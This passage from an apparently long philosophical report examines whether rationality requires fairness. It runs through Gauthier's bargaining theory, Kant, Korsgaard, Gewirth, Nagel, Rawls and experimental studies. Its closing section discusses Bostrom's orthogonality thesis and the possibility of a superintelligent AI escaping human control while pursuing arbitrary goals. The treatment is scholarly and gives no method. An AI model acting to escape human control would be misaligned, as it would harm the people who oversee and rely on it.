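In later work, Gauthier wrote about plans instead of dispositions. He argued that it can be rational to carry out every step of a plan that is better as a whole than the alternatives, including steps that are not best when the time comes. According to an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics*, most game theorists respond that choosing how to deliberate is a move in a larger game, which standard theory can analyse. They can agree that people should bind themselves if they are able to, but they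 deny that someone who remains free to cheat has a self-interested reason not to.

Parfit's objection is more serious than doubts about lie detection because it would apply even if everyone were transparent. It leaves Gauthier with a good argument for wanting to be trustworthy, but a weaker one for thinking that a trustworthy person never acts against reason.

### Dividing the gains from cooperation

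Constrained maximisers also need to know which agreements are fair, and Gauthier proposed a rule for this called minimax relative concession. A person's relative concession is the amount they give up from their best possible outcome, divided by the most they could have gained from an agreement. The rule selects the division that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible.

Suppose Nora and Sam can share the proceeds of a project in any way that satisfies x/100 + y/50 = 1, where x is Nora's money and y is Sam's. If they don't agree, both get nothing. Nora could get at most $100 and Sam at most $50, so their relative concessions are (100 − x)/100 and (50 − y)/50. The larger of these is smallest when both are one half, which gives Nora $50 and Sam $25.

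If Nora can get $20 without an agreement, her largest possible gain is $80. Sam can now get at most $40, because Nora won't accept less than $20. When each gives up half of their possible gain, Nora receives $60 and Sam $20.

| What they get without an agreement | Nora's best outcome | Sam's best outcome | Division under Gauthier's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora $0, Sam $0 | $100 | $50 | Nora $50, Sam $25 |
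| Nora $20, Sam $0 | $100 | $40 | Nora $60, Sam $20 |

Sam loses $5 although he contributes the same as before. Critics object that this kind of agreement reflects bargaining power or, in John Rawls's phrase, "to each according to his threat advantage". The objection is especially strong if Nora has the $20 only because she seized Sam's tools.

Gauthier tried to exclude such cases with a proviso, adapted from John Locke, that people may not bring to the negotiation anything they gained by making others worse off. If Nora's $20 came from Sam's tools, she has to start from zero, and the division returns to $50 and $25. But if she could earn the $20 through her own talent, she still receives $60. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that differences in natural ability could therefore bring back the dominance that the proviso is meant to prevent. It is also unclear why purely self-interested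 people would include someone in the agreement who has nothing to offer them.

A self-interested Nora might ask why she should accept the proviso. Gauthier answered that people have no reason to keep an agreement that rests on coercion once the coercion ends. He imagined slave-owners who free their slaves in return for a promise of continued service, which the former slaves have no reason to keep once they are free. The example shows why the owners should not expect voluntary service, but it does not give them a good reason to give up coercion if they can maintain it. The proviso may therefore be a moral assumption that Gauthier needed to make before the bargaining began.

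Self-interest may not determine the formula either. Another rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics* describe as egalitarian, divides the gains from agreement equally. It gives Nora and Sam $33.33 each when neither has anything to fall back on. Sam would prefer this rule, and Nora would prefer Gauthier's. Two skilled bargainers could settle on either, perhaps because of custom or precedent.

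In 2013, Gauthier stopped treating morality as a bargain between maximisers. He described the parties as rational cooperators who leave no mutual gain unused, and he recommended making the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible. Nora and Sam would still each get half of their potential gain. But he now relied on a different idea of rational action, which the Foole could reject.

Binmore shares some of Gauthier's aims. In *Gauthier and Nash* (Binmore, 1988), he set out to defend a version of Rawls's egalitarian conclusion for people limited only by rational self-interest. In his later work, he treats fairness norms as evolved ways of choosing among the many equilibria of repeated interactions. On that account, people have good reason to follow a fair norm when others do, but reason alone didn't require them to have that norm.

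### Kant and Korsgaard

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant argued that immoral people make exceptions for themselves that they cannot justify. He did not try to show that being fair benefits the person who does it.

1. People act on maxims, or personal rules, such as "I will keep money entrusted to me if nobody can punish me".
2. If a maxim gives one person a good reason to act, it gives the same reason to anyone in the same position.
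3. A rational person therefore acts only on maxims that they could want everyone to follow.

In the trust game at the start of the report, the receiver can return $10 or keep the whole $20. If every receiver kept the money, no sender would pass anything on and receivers would have nothing to keep. A receiver who keeps the $20 therefore relies on most other people not doing the same. Kant made a similar point about people who borrow money on a false promise to repay it.

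An egoist can accept the first two premises and reject the third. A chess player can see that her opponent has a good reason to capture her queen without wanting him to do it. The egoist can likewise agree that everyone has reason to keep the $20 while hoping others return it.

*Why all the fuss?* (Binmore, 2015) compares Kant's principle to a question Binmore's mother used to ask: "Suppose everybody behaved like that?" The obvious reply is that one person's choice doesn't make everybody else choose the same way. Kantians can answer that they are testing whether a rule is justifiable, not predicting what others will do. This answer explains why making an exception of oneself is unfair, but not yet why it is irrational.

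Christine Korsgaard tried to fill this gap in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She argues that people can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. They find reasons in identities they value, such as being a parent or a friend. They need such identities only because they are creatures who act for reasons, so they must also value being such creatures, which Korsgaard calls their humanity. Finally, she argues that reasons are public, much as the meanings of words are, so anyone who values their own humanity must value other people's.

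The step from valuing one's own humanity to valuing everyone else's is the hardest to defend. In a reply in the same book, the philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. The Mafioso reflects on what he does and has an identity that gives him reasons, but he cares nothing for outsiders. Korsgaard answers that if he reflected further, he would find a deeper obligation to give up this role. The Mafioso could reply that he has reflected enough and found no such obligation. To show that he is mistaken, Korsgaard needs her claim that reasons are public, which the Mafioso doubts.

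### Gewirth's argument from agency

Alan Gewirth hoped to start from something that nobody who acts can deny. His argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978) is roughly as follows, from the point of view of any agent.

1. I act for purposes that I regard as good.
2. I need freedom and a basic level of well-being to achieve any purpose, so I must regard them as necessary goods.
3. I must therefore claim a right to them, which means that others ought not to take them away.
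4. My reason for claiming this right is that I am an agent with purposes.
5. Every other agent can give the same reason, so I must accept that they have the same right.

Needing something is different from having a right to it. Suppose two starving people want the same loaf of bread. Each can want the other to step aside, and can fight for the loaf if necessary, without thinking the other has a duty to give it up. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams made this kind of objection to step 3.

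Gewirth's defenders reply that if I accept that others may take what I need in order to act at all, I accept losing something I can't rationally give up. But I can admit that another person has no reason to leave me a loaf of bread I need and still not consent to their taking it. The reply seems to treat their having no duty to leave it as if I had given them permission to take it.

Even if Gewirth is right, his argument may not require equal sharing. Rights to freedom and well-being would rule out theft and many kinds of fraud. But a stranger who offers $1 out of $10 in an ultimatum game doesn't take away the other player's freedom or well-being. Gewirth's principle is therefore a better argument against some kinds of exploitation than for dividing a windfall generously.

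### Nagel's comparison with prudence

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel compared concern for other people with concern for one's own future. Someone who will need to speak Italian next month has a reason to start learning it now, even if she has no desire to. Nagel thought she has this reason because she sees the present as one of many equally real times, and she can also see herself as one of many equally real people. So if her pain gives her a reason to relieve it, he argued, it gives other people a reason too, and their pain gives her a reason to relieve theirs.

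An egoist will dispute the last inference. Henry Sidgwick had already described the distinction between one person and another as "real and fundamental". The egoist will feel next month's embarrassment in Italy herself, but she will never feel a stranger's pain. She can accept that the stranger's pain is real, and that the stranger has a reason to relieve it, without agreeing that she has one too. Nagel himself later accepted that some reasons apply only to particular people.

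His comparison still challenges egoists, who commonly think it irrational to ignore their own future. They need to explain why a reason is weaker when it concerns another person but not when it concerns another time. Someone who cared only about the present could avoid the question, but few egoists would want to defend that view.

### Singer's expanding circle

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Peter Singer proposed that early humans cared about relatives and people who returned favours. Because they lived in groups, they also had to justify their behaviour to one another, and pointing to their own benefit would not persuade others. They therefore began to appeal to standards that others could accept. Once people reason like this, Singer argued, they struggle to find a relevant difference between the suffering of their own group and that of outsiders, and their concern widens. He compared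 reasoning to an escalator that can take people further than they intended to go.

But a person may use impartial arguments only to win over an audience, or follow an argument to its conclusion and still not care. Binmore borrows the phrase "expanding circle" for a different process, in which people extend a social norm from the games it evolved for to new ones that seem similar. Concern for others could widen this way without anyone reasoning impartially.

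Impartial concern also doesn't always favour equal shares. Someone who gives everyone's gains equal weight would choose €11 for themselves and €19 for another person over €10 each. The more reflective students in Madrid made that choice more often, but they also earned an extra euro by making it, so the choice is weak evidence of impartiality.

### Hume, Williams and Sidgwick

All of these arguments depend on the premise that desires can be contrary to reason. David Hume denied this in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He thought that people use reason to discover facts and find means to their ends, but that only passions can move them to act. He wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. On this view, a selfish receiver who understands the trust game and keeps the $20 may be unkind, but has made no mistake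 in reasoning.

Williams developed a broader version of Hume's view in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979). He argued that people have a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from what they already care about. Deliberation can include learning new facts and imagining what an outcome would be like, so a receiver who values honesty might discover a reason to return $10. Another receiver might care about nothing that could lead to this conclusion. We can call that receiver greedy, but Williams thinks we are only bluffing if we insist that they have a reason to return the money.

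Korsgaard pointed out in 1986 that Kantians can accept Williams's condition. If deliberation can produce concern for others by itself, everyone can reach that concern, whatever they wanted at first. Kantians and Humeans agree that a reason must be able to move a rational person, but they disagree about whether reasoning always needs an existing desire to start from. Humeans can't settle this by assuming that it does.

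In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Sidgwick found it self-evident both that people should pursue their own good on the whole and that nobody's good matters more than anyone else's. These principles conflict when helping others requires a real sacrifice. Sidgwick couldn't reconcile them without assuming something like divine rewards for virtue, and he called the problem the dualism of practical reason. If he was right, a receiver who keeps the $20 and one who returns half may both be following a rational principle.

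### The rational and the reasonable

Gauthier's *Bargaining Our Way Into Morality* (1979) begins with Rawls's statement that the theory of justice is part of the theory of rational choice. Rawls later called that statement an error. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he distinguished being rational from being reasonable, though people often use one word for both. Rational people choose their goals and pursue them effectively. Reasonable people are willing to propose fair terms of cooperation and to keep to them if others do.

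Rawls thought that neither the ability to be rational nor the ability to be reasonable could be derived from the other. Someone in a strong bargaining position can make a proposal that is perfectly rational but outrageous. Offering $1 to a responder who is sure to accept it is a small example. In these terms, strategic sophistication is part of being rational and a commitment to fairness is part of being reasonable, so an agent can become more sophisticated without becoming fairer.

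Rawls's best-known thought experiment combines self-interested reasoning with a requirement of fairness. People choose principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own abilities or social position. They may reason entirely about their own interests, but the veil prevents them from favouring themselves. Gauthier's bargainers know what they have, but if Nora and Sam didn't know which of them had the $20 to fall back on, neither could use it as a bargaining advantage.

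The result is fair because Rawls set fair conditions for the choice. He thought reasonable people would see why the veil was appropriate, but didn't claim he could persuade someone who was merely rational. He thus avoids the most doubtful steps in Gauthier's theory, but has no answer that the Foole would have to accept.

### What behaviour can show

Kant and Gewirth made claims about what people ought to do, so clever free-riders don't refute them, just as people who make mistakes in addition don't refute arithmetic. Kantians also use "reason" to mean more than skill at predicting opponents and choosing profitable moves. A grandmaster or a game theorist may have a lot of that skill and never have thought carefully about what they owe to others.

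Fair behaviour by skilled reasoners wouldn't prove Kant right either, because fairness may come from habit. Binmore's example is the Orma, an East African people who contributed generously in a public-goods game run by the anthropologist Jean Ensminger. Her research assistants immediately recognised it as the "harambee" game, after the village collections that pay for projects such as schools. People who refuse to give to a real collection are penalised, but nobody could punish free-riders in the experiment. The players may have been following a familiar rule without working out what fairness required.

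Gauthier's theory is easier to test, because experiments can estimate how often people recognise cooperators (p) and how often exploiters deceive them (q). If p/q is below the threshold, constrained maximisation isn't the more useful disposition. A ratio above the threshold would support Gauthier's claim that it is, but Parfit's objection that acting on a useful disposition can be irrational would remain.

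Claims that better reasoners will actually be moved to act fairly are easier to test. Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that what people have reason to do depends on what they would want if they were fully rational, with all the relevant facts and a coherent set of desires. He claimed that fully rational people would come to want the same thing done in any given situation. He cited past debates over slavery and the rights of workers and women as a sign that moral argument can bring people closer to agreement.

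Nobody is fully rational, so no experiment can refute Smith directly. But if better reasoning tends to bring people's goals together, we might expect better reasoners' goals to converge somewhat. The dictator-game experiments show little sign of convergence on costly generosity. However, these experiments usually measured reasoning with shape puzzles or trick arithmetic questions, which are poor tests of whether people have thought about their goals.

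Professional ethicists are a closer approximation. In 2014, Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared ethics professors with other professors on matters such as voting, giving to charity and replying to students' emails. The ethicists held somewhat stricter views on some issues, including eating meat, but did not clearly behave better on any of them. People choose to become ethicists, just as they choose to become economists, so selection could hide an effect of their training. Even so, the results count against the idea that years of moral reasoning reliably make people behave much better.

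A randomised experiment by Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Singer, published in 2020, found that moral argument affected what students bought. University students studied either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. The experiment used purchase records, which are better evidence than what students say they eat. The share of campus food purchases of about $5 or more that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who studied the ethics of eating meat, and stayed at 52% among the others.

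The result supports Singer's view that argument can widen concern, at least a little. However, some students also watched a video about factory farming, which may have worked by arousing sympathy. The researchers also gave the students arguments for one side of a question and did not train them to reason better in general. A lesson with well-chosen arguments for self-interest might move behaviour in the opposite direction, as the lesson in Ifcher and Zarghamee's experiment seems to have done.

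### Intelligence and final goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, good or bad. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence, he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. A system could be far better than any human at these tasks and still have the sole aim of making as many paperclips as possible.

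The thesis is a claim about what is possible, so a correlation between intelligence and fairness wouldn't refute it. One brilliant but ruthless agent also wouldn't show that most intelligent agents are ruthless. Some language models have similar strategic skill but cooperate at very different rates. This is consistent with the thesis, but it is weak evidence about agents far more capable than those models.

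Bostrom's orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if a fully rational being in Kant's sense would have to be moral, an excellent planner might not be fully rational in that sense. The thesis is therefore compatible with Kant's claim about what reason requires, though it conflicts with the idea that skill at planning alone makes an agent fair.

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected to combining Bostrom's orthogonality thesis with the claim that AI could become superintelligent and escape human control. They argue that this claim requires human-like general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on goals and ask whether they are worth pursuing, while the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for a narrower skill at achieving whatever goals a system has. An argument that relies on both would therefore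 use "intelligence" in two senses.

Müller and Cannon are right that the two senses differ, but an agent that can question its goals may still decide to keep them. Cohen's Mafioso can ask whether his code is worth following and conclude that it is. They would need a further argument, like Korsgaard's, to show that reflection would lead him to treat outsiders fairly.
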